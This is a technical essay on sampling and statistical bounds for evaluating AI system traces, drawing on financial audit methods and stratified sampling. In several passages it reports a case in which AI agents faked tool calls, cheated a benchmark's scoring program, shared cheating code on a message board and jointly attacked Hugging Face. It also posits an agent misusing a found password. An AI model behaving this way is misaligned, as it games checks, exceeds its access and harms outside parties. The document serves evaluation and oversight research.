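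The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. In the second, the probe had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the third, it had to distinguish lies from honest replies by four language models. For the second and third tasks, Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe ranks a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

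| Task | More data | More access to the model | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, for larger probes | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises by about 0.19 in all | Rarely helps |
| Lies | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | First internal layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less | AUROC rises by at most 0.035, with 3,000 transcripts |

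A fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so it makes sense that more outputs help most. When answers were swapped, a probe given only the final predictions stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or number of queries. Each false answer was plausible. Similarly, reading more records may not help an auditor who suspects that a company has altered them.

For detecting lies, more transcripts could only partly make up for a lack of access to the model's internal layers. On average, 3,000 transcripts without access to any layer gave an AUROC of 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with access to one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the AUROC reached 0.98. The exception was Mistral, one of the four models, for which more transcripts could make up for the missing access.

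These scores were for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds. For probes with access to internal layers, training on more transcripts of the original kind usually made scores on new kinds slightly worse, possibly because the probes had learned features specific to that original kind. Goyal and colleagues warn that their exchange rates may not hold for other audits, and the first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. Still, their results suggest that an auditor should decide what she wants to detect before negotiating over access and records.

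### Choosing the unit

An evaluator with a good frame still has to decide what to draw from it. She could draw single turns (one message and its reply, or one step of an agent), whole conversations, whole agent runs, or everything one user or organisation did in a week.

Suppose a service produces a billion agent turns a day, in 20 million runs of 50 turns. In 1,000 of those runs, the agent comes across a password in turn 12 while reading a settings file, and in turn 40 uses it to log in to a server the user never mentioned. Each turn looks ordinary by itself, and only someone who sees both can tell that the agent had no permission to use that password.

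If the evaluator draws a million turns at random, each turn has a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection, so the chance that she draws both turns of the pair in a particular failing run is one in a million. Across all 1,000 failing runs, she has about one chance in a thousand of seeing even one complete pair. If she instead draws 20,000 whole runs, she reads the same number of turns but has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of these failures in full.

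Some failures are visible only in a still larger unit. A user may split a harmful request over several conversations, each of which looks innocent. On the message board in the Hugging Face case, agents cut files into pieces to post them. The copy METR worked from had about 1.2 million entries, and the vast majority were fragments of some 6,000 files, each spread over hundreds or thousands of entries. Anyone who sampled single entries would mostly have drawn meaningless strings of characters.

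The unit of observation also changes the prevalence. Suppose each run has 50 turns, and one run in a thousand contains a single false claim. The prevalence is then 1,000 per million runs but 20 per million turns. If each user makes ten runs a day and no user sees more than one false claim, it is 10,000 per million users per day. All three figures describe the same behaviour. To work out the expected harm, the evaluator has to count exposure in the same unit as prevalence. If she multiplied the prevalence per run by the number of turns, her estimate would be 50 times too high.

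Large units are harder to grade. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of clean turns, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, of clean 50-turn runs. *ASSERT* describes the same effect when a grader checks one transcript against many criteria. Large units can also be too long for people to read in full. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so METR had to leave much of the reading to AI assistants. One assistant missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

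### How much dependent traces are worth

Sampling whole runs preserves the context of each turn, but turns from the same run are not independent evidence. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may go wrong in ten later turns because of that one error.

Let m be the number of turns in a run, p the chance that a turn fails, and ρ the correlation between two turns in the same run. If the turns were independent, the variance of the number of failures in a run would be m × p(1 − p). Correlation adds ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of turns, which gives

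variance = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the *design effect*. The number of turns divided by the design effect is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent turns that would carry as much information. For a million turns from 20,000 runs of 50, with a correlation of 0.2:

design effect = 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8

effective sample size = 1,000,000 / 10.8 ≈ 93,000

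The standard error is about 3.3 times what the evaluator would calculate by treating the turns as independent. Her effective sample size would be one million if turns within a run were uncorrelated, and 20,000 if all the turns in a run always failed or succeeded together.

When failures are rare and every failing run contains the same number of failing turns, the design effect is almost exactly that number. A correlation of 0.2 then means that about 11 of the 50 turns fail in each failing run.

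The evaluator's million clean turns come from 20,000 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 150 failing runs per million. If failing runs average 10.8 failing turns, that is about 32 failing turns per million, more than ten times the bound of 3 she would get by applying the rule to turns directly. A clean sample contains no failing run, so she can't tell from it how many turns would fail in one. If she has no other evidence about this, she should report the bound of 150 per million runs, which does not depend on the correlation within a run.

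Runs can be correlated too. If the 20,000 runs came from 400 organisations with 50 runs each, and the correlation within an organisation were only 0.05, the design effect would be 3.45 and the runs would give about as much information as 5,800 independent ones. The bound would rise from 150 to about 520 per million runs.

The evaluator could increase the effective sample size by taking fewer turns from each run and drawing from more runs. Five random turns from each of 200,000 runs also total a million, and with the same correlation they are equivalent to about 556,000 independent turns. This works well for a failure that is visible in a single turn, such as an insult, but poorly for the stolen password, because she would rarely get both of the turns she needs.

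### Agents in contact with each other

Copies of one model may fail together because they tend to respond to similar situations in similar ways. In the Hugging Face case, many also had the same kind of faulty task. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Once the agents could message each other, one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did.

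The faked tool calls spread after an agent posted a working method to the board on 9 July, with code that others could reuse. At least three agents seem to have faked calls earlier, but their methods did not spread. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 runs had successfully tampered with their tool calls. One agent coordinated much of the wider effort to cheat the benchmark's scoring program. METR checked 30 runs at random and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent.

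The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. It began on 11 July, and by that afternoon most of the agents then active on the board had joined. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were reading and answering each other's messages, so their behaviour was probably correlated. Even a correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of about 121, so the 1,200 agents would provide only as much information as about ten independent ones, and the correlation may well have been higher. Treating them as 1,200 independent trials would give an estimated failure rate of 58% with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 61%, which would be much too narrow.

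The 58% also depends on the sampling frame. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 were at most a few per cent of the total. Neither figure can be used to predict what would happen in another batch of agents. There may be no attack if nobody starts a message board, but hundreds may join if somebody does. To estimate how often that happens, an evaluator would have to count each connected group of agents as one observation and study many separate groups, and this incident provides only one.

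## Why methods from financial auditing do not carry over directly

Financial auditors also have to draw conclusions from records they cannot read in full, and one entry in a company's books can matter more than thousands of others. They therefore sample units of money instead of records, a method called *monetary unit sampling*. It is still in regular use, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), written for auditors of federal agencies, includes example documentation for it.

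An AI evaluator can't directly use this method to report an upper limit on total harm from a few hundred traces, because the method relies on a fact about invoices that isn't true of traces.

### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

Suppose a company's books list 10,000 unpaid invoices worth $20 million in total, and an auditor wants to know whether the company has overstated them. A misstatement is *material* if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the company's financial statements. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the auditor considers the *tolerable misstatement*, which is the most that the invoice total could be misstated, combined with any misstatements elsewhere, without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. In this example, it is $500,000.

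The auditor then treats each of the 20 million dollars as a sampling unit:

1. She lists the invoices with a running total, so that every dollar from 1 to 20 million belongs to one invoice.
2. She draws 120 random numbers between 1 and 20 million.
3. She examines the whole of each invoice that contains a drawn dollar, and works out what fraction of its recorded value is false. If an invoice for $2,000 should have been for $1,500, the fraction is 25%.
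4. She averages the 120 fractions and multiplies by $20 million to estimate the total overstatement.

An auditor who samples individual dollars selects large invoices more often because they contain more dollars. A $50,000 invoice has about a 26% chance of selection, compared with 0.3% for a $500 invoice.

The number 120 comes from the rule of three. An invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded value, so if the total overstatement is $500,000, at least one dollar in 40 belongs to a misstated invoice. The chance that all 120 draws miss those invoices is then at most (39/40)^120, or 4.8%. If the auditor finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the overstatement is below $500,000. In general,

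draws needed ≈ 3 × total recorded value / tolerable misstatement

*Audit sampling* (2023), a review of seven large audit firms by Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), provides a check on this formula. The FRC entered the same case into each firm's sample-size tool, with a balance of £31.5 million, a threshold of £1.2 million and no evidence from other tests. The formula gives 79 items for this case, and the firms' tools gave between 71 and 79.

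The method is especially good at finding large errors. Suppose the $500,000 is all in one fictitious invoice. An auditor who picks 120 of the 10,000 invoices at random has a 1.2% chance of selecting it, but an auditor who draws 120 dollars has a 95% chance. Drawing dollars also has a 95% chance of finding a fictitious invoice if the company has invented 1,000 of them for $500 each, so the auditor doesn't need to know beforehand whether she is looking for one large fraud or many small ones.

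### Letting predictions guide the draw

Auditors can also use predictions of where the errors are. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor whose AI system predicts how badly each transaction is misstated. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions will be for a new company, so the auditor needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on their accuracy.

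Let π be a transaction's share of the total recorded value and f the fraction of the transaction's value that is false. The auditor wants to know m, the false share of the whole account, which is the sum of π × f over all transactions. She examines one transaction at a time and may set the chance of selection, q, higher for transactions that have large values and are predicted to be largely false. She counts each result as f × π/q. Dividing by q corrects for the unequal chances, provided that none is zero.

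She then tests every possible value of m with an imaginary betting game that is fair if that value is the true one. She starts each game with one dollar, places a bet before every draw, and rejects the value if her dollar ever grows to 20. In a fair game this happens at most one time in 20, so she keeps the true value at least 95% of the time. Shekhar and colleagues prove that this holds for any way of choosing the transactions and the bets. If her predictions are poor, her bets earn less and she has to examine more transactions, but the guarantee still holds. She can also stop whenever the range of remaining values is narrow enough.

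Even this method needs a limit on the size of each error. To reject a high value of m, the auditor has to bet that the errors she draws will be small, and she must never bet so much that one bad draw could leave her in debt. If an error could be any size, no bet would be safe, so she could never reject a high value. Shekhar and colleagues assume that f is at most 1, because a company that records a sale can lose at most the recorded amount if the money never arrives.

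### Invoices and traces

These auditing methods need a finite list of items and a known size for each item, and no item's error can be larger than its size. AI traces only partly meet the first condition. One day's logs are a finite list, but a claim about future safety also covers traces that don't exist yet.

Traces have recorded sizes, such as the number of tokens, the cost of computing the answer or the number of users involved, but none of these limits how much harm a trace can do. An agent can delete a company's customer database with a command of a dozen tokens that costs less than a cent to produce, while a 100,000-token draft of a novel may harm nobody. The number of users does not limit the number of victims either, since a single user who gets help with a cyberattack can harm people who have never used the system.

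An evaluator could still follow the auditor's steps with tokens in place of dollars. If she found no failures in 120 draws, she could conclude that fewer than one token in 40 belongs to a failing trace. That would be correct, but it would not put a limit on harm. Sampling by token may even make her less likely to draw the worst traces. If the average trace has 3,000 tokens and the trace with the deletion has 300, she is one-tenth as likely to draw it as she would be if all traces were equally likely to be drawn.

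Financial auditors have a similar difficulty with understatement. If a company records a supplier's bill as $100 when it owes $1 million, monetary unit sampling is very unlikely to select the bill, because the chance of selection depends on the recorded value. It cannot select a bill that the company left out. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors have to look for omitted bills in another source, such as payments the company made after the end of the year. A harmful trace resembles the understated bill because it may show a small, routine action while the damage appears somewhere else. An evaluator may therefore learn more from customer complaints, restored backups or security alerts than from the trace.

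### Expected loss with and without a cap

Suppose two systems each fail once in 10 million traces. A failure costs $100 on the first and $10 billion on the second, so the expected loss over a million traces is $10 for the first and $1 billion for the second. Yet a random sample of a million traces from either system has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. If both samples are clean, an evaluator cannot use them to tell which system is which.

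If she knows that no trace can cause a loss greater than M, she can do better. The mean loss is then at most M times the failure rate, so after n clean traces the rule of three gives, with 95% confidence,

mean loss per trace ≤ 3M/n

| Cap on the loss from one trace | Bound on mean loss per trace after a million clean traces | Clean traces needed for a bound of one cent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.0003 | 30,000 |
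| $10,000 | $0.03 | 3 million |
| $1 million | $3 | 300 million |
| $10 billion | $30,000 | 3 trillion |

The evaluator needs only a small sample if the cap is $100, but with a cap of $10 billion would need over eight years of clean traffic from a service that produces a billion traces a day.

If the sample contains some failures, an evaluator can bound the average harm per interaction by multiplying M, the maximum harm from one failure, by the upper confidence bound on the failure rate. This treats every failure as if it caused the maximum harm, so the bound is higher than necessary when most failures are mild. Statisticians have found tighter intervals for quantities with a known range. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) proves that Gaffke's interval becomes equivalent to the ordinary textbook interval as the sample grows, but the interval's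 guarantee still depends on knowing the range.

The textbook interval, which is the average loss plus or minus about two standard errors, can be computed without a cap, but it fails on a clean sample. Every loss is zero, so the average and standard error are too, and the formula gives an expected loss of exactly zero for the $10 billion system. The formula can also fail in less extreme cases. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 44 benchmark problems in which a program estimates an average by simulation. With 1,000 simulation runs per interval, the 95% intervals contained the true average significantly less than 95% of the time in ten of the 44.

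*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves that without restrictions on the distribution, no finite sample can give a useful confidence bound on its mean, so a better formula would not solve the problem. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) presents the proof with a focus on upper bounds for quantities that can't be negative, such as losses.

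The proof adds a very rare, very large loss to an ordinary system. Suppose a formula turns any n losses into an upper bound on the mean that is correct at least 95% of the time for every possible system. We can alter any system so that each trace has a tiny probability q of causing a huge loss L instead of its usual one. A sample of n traces from the altered system contains none of these huge losses with probability (1 − q)^n, which is close to 1 if q is small enough. A sample without them looks exactly like one from the original system, so the formula gives the same bound.

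But the altered system's mean loss is at least q × L, and L has no upper limit, so however small q is, we can choose L to make the mean exceed any figure. To be correct for the altered system, the formula must give a bound above that figure, and it must do the same for the original system, because the two systems' samples can't be told apart. Since this holds for every figure, a formula that is correct 95% of the time must give an infinite bound at least 95% of the time, even for a system that never fails.

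Suppose an evaluator reads a million traces, finds no losses, and reports that the mean loss is at most $1 per trace. A system that loses $10 billion once in every 10 million traces, on average, has a mean loss of $1,000 per trace, yet a sample of a million of its traces would show no losses about nine times in ten.

Bahadur and Savage's result also covers an evaluator who decides as she reads whether to continue, provided she eventually stops. She can still obtain a lower bound on the mean, because the losses she has seen are evidence that it is not too small. Budde and colleagues give a method for computing such a bound when the largest possible value is unknown. In their tests, each tenfold increase in simulation runs reduced the gap between the lower bound and the true mean by a factor of 2.6 on average.

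To get an upper bound, the evaluator needs an assumption from outside the sample. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that a known finite range is enough. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists two other assumptions that existing methods use, a value for the variance and a condition on how quickly large values become rare. Chen notes that the same argument rules out an upper bound on the variance, so the evaluator can't get that value from her sample. The condition on large values is an assumption about catastrophes, which a sample containing only small losses cannot confirm.

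### Permissions, reach and reversibility

When a trace has no recorded value, an evaluator could use other facts about it to judge what is at stake. One is the agent's *permissions*, meaning what the system allows it to do, such as read a file, change production code or send money. Another is its *reach*, the number of people, machines or accounts its actions can affect. A third is *reversibility*, how easily someone could undo the damage. Less is at stake when an agent edits one file with a backup than when it sends a software update to a million devices.

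An evaluator can sometimes use a permission the way an auditor uses a recorded value. Suppose a company gives each run of a purchasing agent a spending limit, and its payment system refuses anything above that limit. If the limits for a month's runs add up to $20 million, an evaluator can sample dollars of spending limit as an auditor samples dollars of invoices. If she finds no improper payments in 120 draws, she can be 95% confident that the agent misspent less than $500,000. This bound doesn't cover other harms, such as the agent sending confidential data to a supplier while placing a $10 order.

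Most permissions come with no dollar figure for the harm they allow. An evaluator can rank "may change production code" above "may read files", but she can't add the two together. She could assign a dollar value to each, but the resulting bound on the mean loss would be only as good as those values. Suppose she assumes that a read-only agent can do at most $1,000 of damage in a run. A million clean runs would then give an upper bound of 0.3 cents on the mean loss per run. If the agent finds an administrator's password in one run in 10 million and does $1 billion of damage with it, the true mean loss is $100 per run, over 30,000 times the bound. The million sampled runs would still have a 90% chance of all being clean.

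Agents sometimes exceed the access their operators meant to give them. Ranking systems by their intended permissions would have placed the agents that attacked Hugging Face at low risk, because OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. It would place a chat system with no tools even lower, although a user can act on the dangerous instructions the system writes.

An action's reach can grow after the trace ends. In the Hugging Face incident, a method for faking tool calls spread to other runs within a day of one agent posting it. An evaluator who saw only the original post would have recorded a single message on an internal board. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on somebody noticing it in time. A company can restore a corrupted table from a backup on the same day, but after a month it may have paid the wrong people using the corrupted figures. An action that is easy to reverse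 on its own may also be one step in a plan with permanent effects.

An auditor can use an invoice's recorded value both to find the important items and to cap the error in each. An evaluator can often use permissions, reach and reversibility to find the important items, and they don't have to be accurate for that purpose, just as Shekhar and colleagues' predictions don't. They can provide a cap only where something outside the agent enforces a limit on the loss.

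### Audit rules that evaluators can still use

Some audit rules don't depend on recorded values. Under the PCAOB standard, for example, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one that could contain an error as large as the tolerable misstatement, and then sample from the rest.

An AI evaluator can do the same for the internal agent in the first section, which produces 2,000 traces a day. At one minute per trace, four or five people could read them all. This removes the sampling error for that agent's recorded traces, but readers can still miss failures in the traces they read. The evaluator should also record why she chose those traces for full examination. The FRC review found that auditors rarely recorded their reasons for selecting key items. When they did, they usually gave a rule such as "everything over 50%" of the materiality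 threshold, with little or no explanation of why they chose 50%.

Before they see any results, auditors also decide how much error they will tolerate. *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees* (Kato and Nakagawa, 2026) turns this into a procedure for a finite list of items that each pass or fail. The auditor first fixes a tolerable failure rate and the risks she will accept of wrongly passing or wrongly failing the company. She uses these to calculate an upper and a lower boundary for the failure rate at each stage of the audit. She then examines items one at a time and stops when the failure rate so far crosses either boundary. If it never does, she examines the whole list and knows the rate exactly.

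For AI systems, the tolerable failure rate has to depend on how severe the failure is. Suppose a company will tolerate an expected loss of $10,000 a day from a service that produces a billion traces a day. If a failure costs $100, the company can tolerate 100 failures a day, or one in 10 million traces. An evaluator needs about 30 million traces with no failures to support the claim that the rate is no higher than that. If a failure costs $1 million, the company can tolerate only one every 100 days, and the evaluator needs about 300 billion traces with no failures, which is the service's entire output for 300 days. An evaluator who does this calculation first can learn which failures she can test for by sampling and which need other evidence.

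When auditors find errors in a sample, they have to project them to the whole population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines every twentieth item on a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000, which she projects to $60,000. It isn't enough for the company to correct only the items she examined. Similarly, if an evaluator finds three failures in 10,000 traces sampled at random from a billion produced each day, she estimates 300,000 failures a day, and the developer can't bring that estimate to zero by fixing those three.

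The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2022), the British edition of the international sampling standard, allows auditors to treat an error as an unrepresentative anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work has made them highly certain that it is one. It also requires them to count an item as an error if they have no suitable way to examine it, for instance because documents are lost. Under this rule, if 20 of an evaluator's 10,000 AI traces are missing too many steps to judge and the rest are clean, her upper bound on the failure rate rises from 300 per million to about 2,900.

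Projection works well for counts of common failures but badly for rare, large losses. If a random sample of 10,000 traces from a billion includes a loss of $1 million, the projected loss for the day is $100 billion. If it doesn't, that kind of loss adds nothing to the projection. Projections from many samples would average out to the right figure, but an evaluator with one sample will usually get an estimate that is much too low, and occasionally one that is far too high.

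## Sampling more heavily where risk looks higher

An evaluator usually has some idea of where failures are likely. A safety classifier may already score every trace, or she may know that long agent runs go wrong more often than short chats. She can read more of the riskier traces and still estimate the failure rate of the whole population, as long as she corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

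### Weighting each result

The procedure has four steps:

1. A cheap automatic system gives every trace a risk score.
2. The evaluator uses the scores to divide the traces into groups, called *strata*, or to set a separate inclusion probability for each trace.
3. She draws traces at random with those probabilities and grades them.
4. She counts each failure as one divided by the inclusion probability of its trace.

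Strata can be based on something other than a risk score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests sampling across transcripts of different lengths. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends choosing some audits at random, or by stratified sampling across an organisation's units, so that auditors can track trends.

The fourth step is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which its inventors published in 1952. If πᵢ is the inclusion probability of trace i,

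estimated failures = sum of 1/πᵢ over the failing traces in the sample

A failing trace with a 1 in 20 chance of being sampled counts as 20 failures when it is sampled, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the risk scores are poor.

Suppose a service has produced 100 million traces and a classifier flags 0.1% of them. An evaluator reads 5,000 flagged traces and 5,000 unflagged ones, and finds failures in 2% of the flagged traces and none of the unflagged ones.

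| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100,000 | 99.9 million |
| Traces read | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 1 in 20 | 1 in 19,980 |
| Failures found | 100 | 0 |
| Estimated failures in the group | 2,000 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound on failures in the group | about 2,400 | about 60,000 |

Her estimate for the whole population is 2,000 failures. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the group that looks safe, because zero failures in 5,000 traces still allows a rate of 600 per million, and that group has 99.9 million traces. One failure found there would have counted as 19,980 and raised her estimate to about 22,000. A false alarm by the grader would have done the same, so she should have someone check such a finding carefully before she reports it.

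A uniform random sample of 10,000 traces would contain 0.2 of the flagged failures on average, and about four times in five it would contain none. The stratified sample gives the evaluator 100 failures to study. But if the uniform sample contained no failures, the upper bound for the whole population would be 30,000 failures, about half the bound from the stratified sample. This bound is lower because nearly all of the 10,000 traces would come from the unflagged group, compared with 5,000 in the stratified sample.

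### How many traces to read in each group

Let N_h be the number of traces in stratum h, n_h the number she reads, and S_h the standard deviation of the results within the stratum. For a failure rate of p_h, S_h is very nearly √[p_h(1 − p_h)]. The variance of the estimated number of failures is

sum over strata of N_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × S_h² / n_h

Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to divide a fixed total of n readings to make this variance as small as possible:

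n_h = n × N_h S_h / (sum of N_h S_h over all strata)

A stratum should get more readings if it is larger or its results vary more. For the flagged group, N_h S_h is 100,000 × 0.14 = 14,000. For the unflagged group, it depends on a failure rate that the evaluator doesn't know. The next table shows the best division of 10,000 readings for several possible values of that rate, and the standard error of the estimated total under three designs.

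| Failures among the unflagged | Flagged traces to read under Neyman's rule | Standard error, uniform sample | Standard error, 5,000 from each group | Standard error, Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,976 | 4,470 | 280 | 280 |
| 100 | 1,229 | 4,580 | 1,430 | 1,140 |
| 1,000 | 424 | 5,480 | 4,470 | 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 138 | 10,950 | 14,140 | 10,130 |

Reading 5,000 traces from each group is the best split only if the 99.9 million unflagged traces contain about two failures. This split still beats a uniform sample as long as they contain fewer than about 2,000, which means the classifier has flagged at least half of all failures.

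A small standard error can also mislead her when failures are this rare. If there are 100 failures among the unflagged traces, a sample of 5,000 will miss them all about 199 times in 200, and she will report roughly 2,000 failures. About one time in 200, she will find one and report 22,000.

Neyman's rule requires the standard deviation of each stratum before anyone has graded the traces. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) call the rule generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models, because estimating the standard deviations would take many labels. *TS-Neyman* (2026) treats dividing the sample among strata as a series of decisions. The evaluator starts with a pilot sample from every stratum and updates the plan as results arrive.

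When failures are rare, a pilot is little help in deciding how to split the readings between flagged and unflagged traces. Suppose the evaluator reads 500 unflagged traces and finds no failures. That result is consistent with a failure rate of zero among unflagged traces, and also with the 95% upper bound of 0.6%. Neyman's rule puts all 10,000 readings in the flagged group if she uses zero, but only 18 if she uses 0.6%, with the rest going to the unflagged group.

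*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found a milder version of this problem when it tested image classifiers. On one dataset, Neyman's rule gave too few labels to the images the classifier seemed almost certain to get right, although results in that group varied considerably. On another, the classifier did make few errors in that group, and the rule brought a large gain over sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. An evaluator who can't tell which case applies should set a minimum number of readings for the group that looks safe, based on the upper bound she needs there.

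### When failures differ in severity

To estimate total harm instead of the number of failures, she can replace S_h with the standard deviation of harm. If every failure in stratum h does c_h units of harm, this gives

n_h proportional to N_h × c_h × √[p_h(1 − p_h)]

*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) applies the same principle to forecasting unusual episodes in share prices. Multiplying a stratum's results by a weight multiplies their standard deviation by the same amount, so a stratum with a larger weight should get more readings. In the paper, the weight compensates for the rarity of the episodes. With that weight, if 1% of cases are positive and the two classes vary equally before weighting, dividing the sample equally between the classes is about 25 times as efficient as dividing it in proportion to their size.

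Now suppose a million of the unflagged traces come from agents that can change production code, and a failure in one of those traces does 1,000 times as much harm as any other failure. The evaluator assumes a failure rate of one per million among all the unflagged traces.

| Group | Traces | Harm per failure | Traces to read, to count failures | Traces to read, to estimate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
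| Flagged | 100,000 | 1 | 1,229 | 126 |
| Unflagged, coding agents | 1 million | 1,000 | 88 | 8,985 |
| Unflagged, all others | 98.9 million | 1 | 8,683 | 889 |

If she finds no failures in the agents' traces, the upper bound on harm from the agents is about 33 million units after reading 88 traces and about 330,000 after reading 8,985. Both figures assume that a failure does at most 1,000 units of harm. If severity varies within a group, c_h should be the square root of the average squared severity, and a single catastrophe could dominate that figure.

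### A system in daily use

The image-sharing site Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for more than a year, as its employees Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The system measures the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy, so an image with a million views counts a million times as much as an image with one. Confirmed user reports correlate only weakly with this measure, since people often don't report the violating content they see, and some were looking for it.

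Each image or video gets a sampling weight of

views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero. New content without a score receives a substitute score, such as the day's median, so it stays in the sampling frame.

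To draw a sample of m items from tens of millions, the system gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −log(U) divided by the item's weight, and keeps the m items with the smallest results. Heavily weighted items tend to get small results, so the system is more likely to keep them. It needs to hold only m items in memory at a time.

An AI model then labels the sampled items against the written policy. In the estimate, each item counts in proportion to its views divided by its selection probability. With both exponents at 1, the views cancel. Ignoring ε, the estimate becomes

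prevalence = (sum of 1/score over the violating items) / (sum of 1/score over all sampled items)

A violating item with a score of 0.01 therefore counts 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. If the enforcement models start scoring one kind of content twice as high, the system selects that content about twice as often and counts each item half as much. The weighting removes the bias from sampling by score, but the scores still affect the precision of the estimate.

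In three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by views alone. Daily samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items typically let Pinterest detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence.

Before launching a measure, Pinterest requires the prevalence from AI labels to be within a set tolerance of the prevalence from majority votes of three human reviewers. After launch, people label a random part of each day's sample, and the company retests the AI labeller on expert-labelled examples. In internal tests, the AI's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. Pinterest estimates that AI labels cost about 95% less per thousand than human ones, that the system labels about 100 times as many items, and that results arrive within 24 hours instead of days or weeks.

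Dobi and colleagues keep the absolute prevalence levels confidential, so outsiders can't check the production estimates. They also published a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the policy. With samples of 10,000, setting γ to 1 instead of 0 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Setting it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times wider than at 1. When sampling favours high-scoring items this strongly, the sample contains very few low-scoring items, each with a very large weight, so the estimate varies widely depending on which ones are drawn.

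They also made the risk score worse while leaving everything else unchanged. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the interval widened by 27% when the score was moderately worse and by 63% when it was severely worse.

An evaluator of AI traces could replace views with a measure of stakes, such as an agent's permissions. But Pinterest's estimates are precise because each sample contains many violations, including some with low scores. If an evaluator finds no failures among the low-scoring traces she samples, she cannot use weighting to estimate how many she missed.

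### Protection against a poor score

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine the two versions of the second step. They divide the population into strata, sample each in proportion to its size, and use scores to choose items within each stratum. Bad scores therefore can't reduce the number of readings a stratum gets. They tested this on six datasets by comparing each design's mean squared error with that of simple random sampling.

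On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, with a relative efficiency of 0.92, while the combined design reached 1.65. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where the strata themselves didn't help, the combined design reached 8.97 with 100 labels. But on another set of digits, it reached only 2.20, while sampling by score alone reached 3.44.

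Shekhar and colleagues offer financial auditors another protection. They use the AI system's predictions both to choose transactions and to adjust the estimate, and they set the size of the adjustment by how well the predictions have matched the audited results so far. If the predictions and results are unrelated, the adjustment shrinks towards zero.

### Scanning every trace

Having an AI grader check every trace and report the total may seem simpler than sampling if a classifier can already score 100 million traces. Some people propose this in auditing. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that reads customer statements, compares them with the company's records, and passes discrepancies to human auditors. It argues that testing whole populations instead of small samples eliminates sampling bias.

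A scan has no sampling error, and it can find individual failures soon enough for someone to act on them. In the example, a complete scan followed by human review of the 100,000 flagged traces would find all 2,000 failures in that group, instead of 100. But a scan applies an imperfect instrument to every record, and its output doesn't show which failures it missed.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an automated check that their company ran on every test conversation with its food and drink ordering agent. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two.

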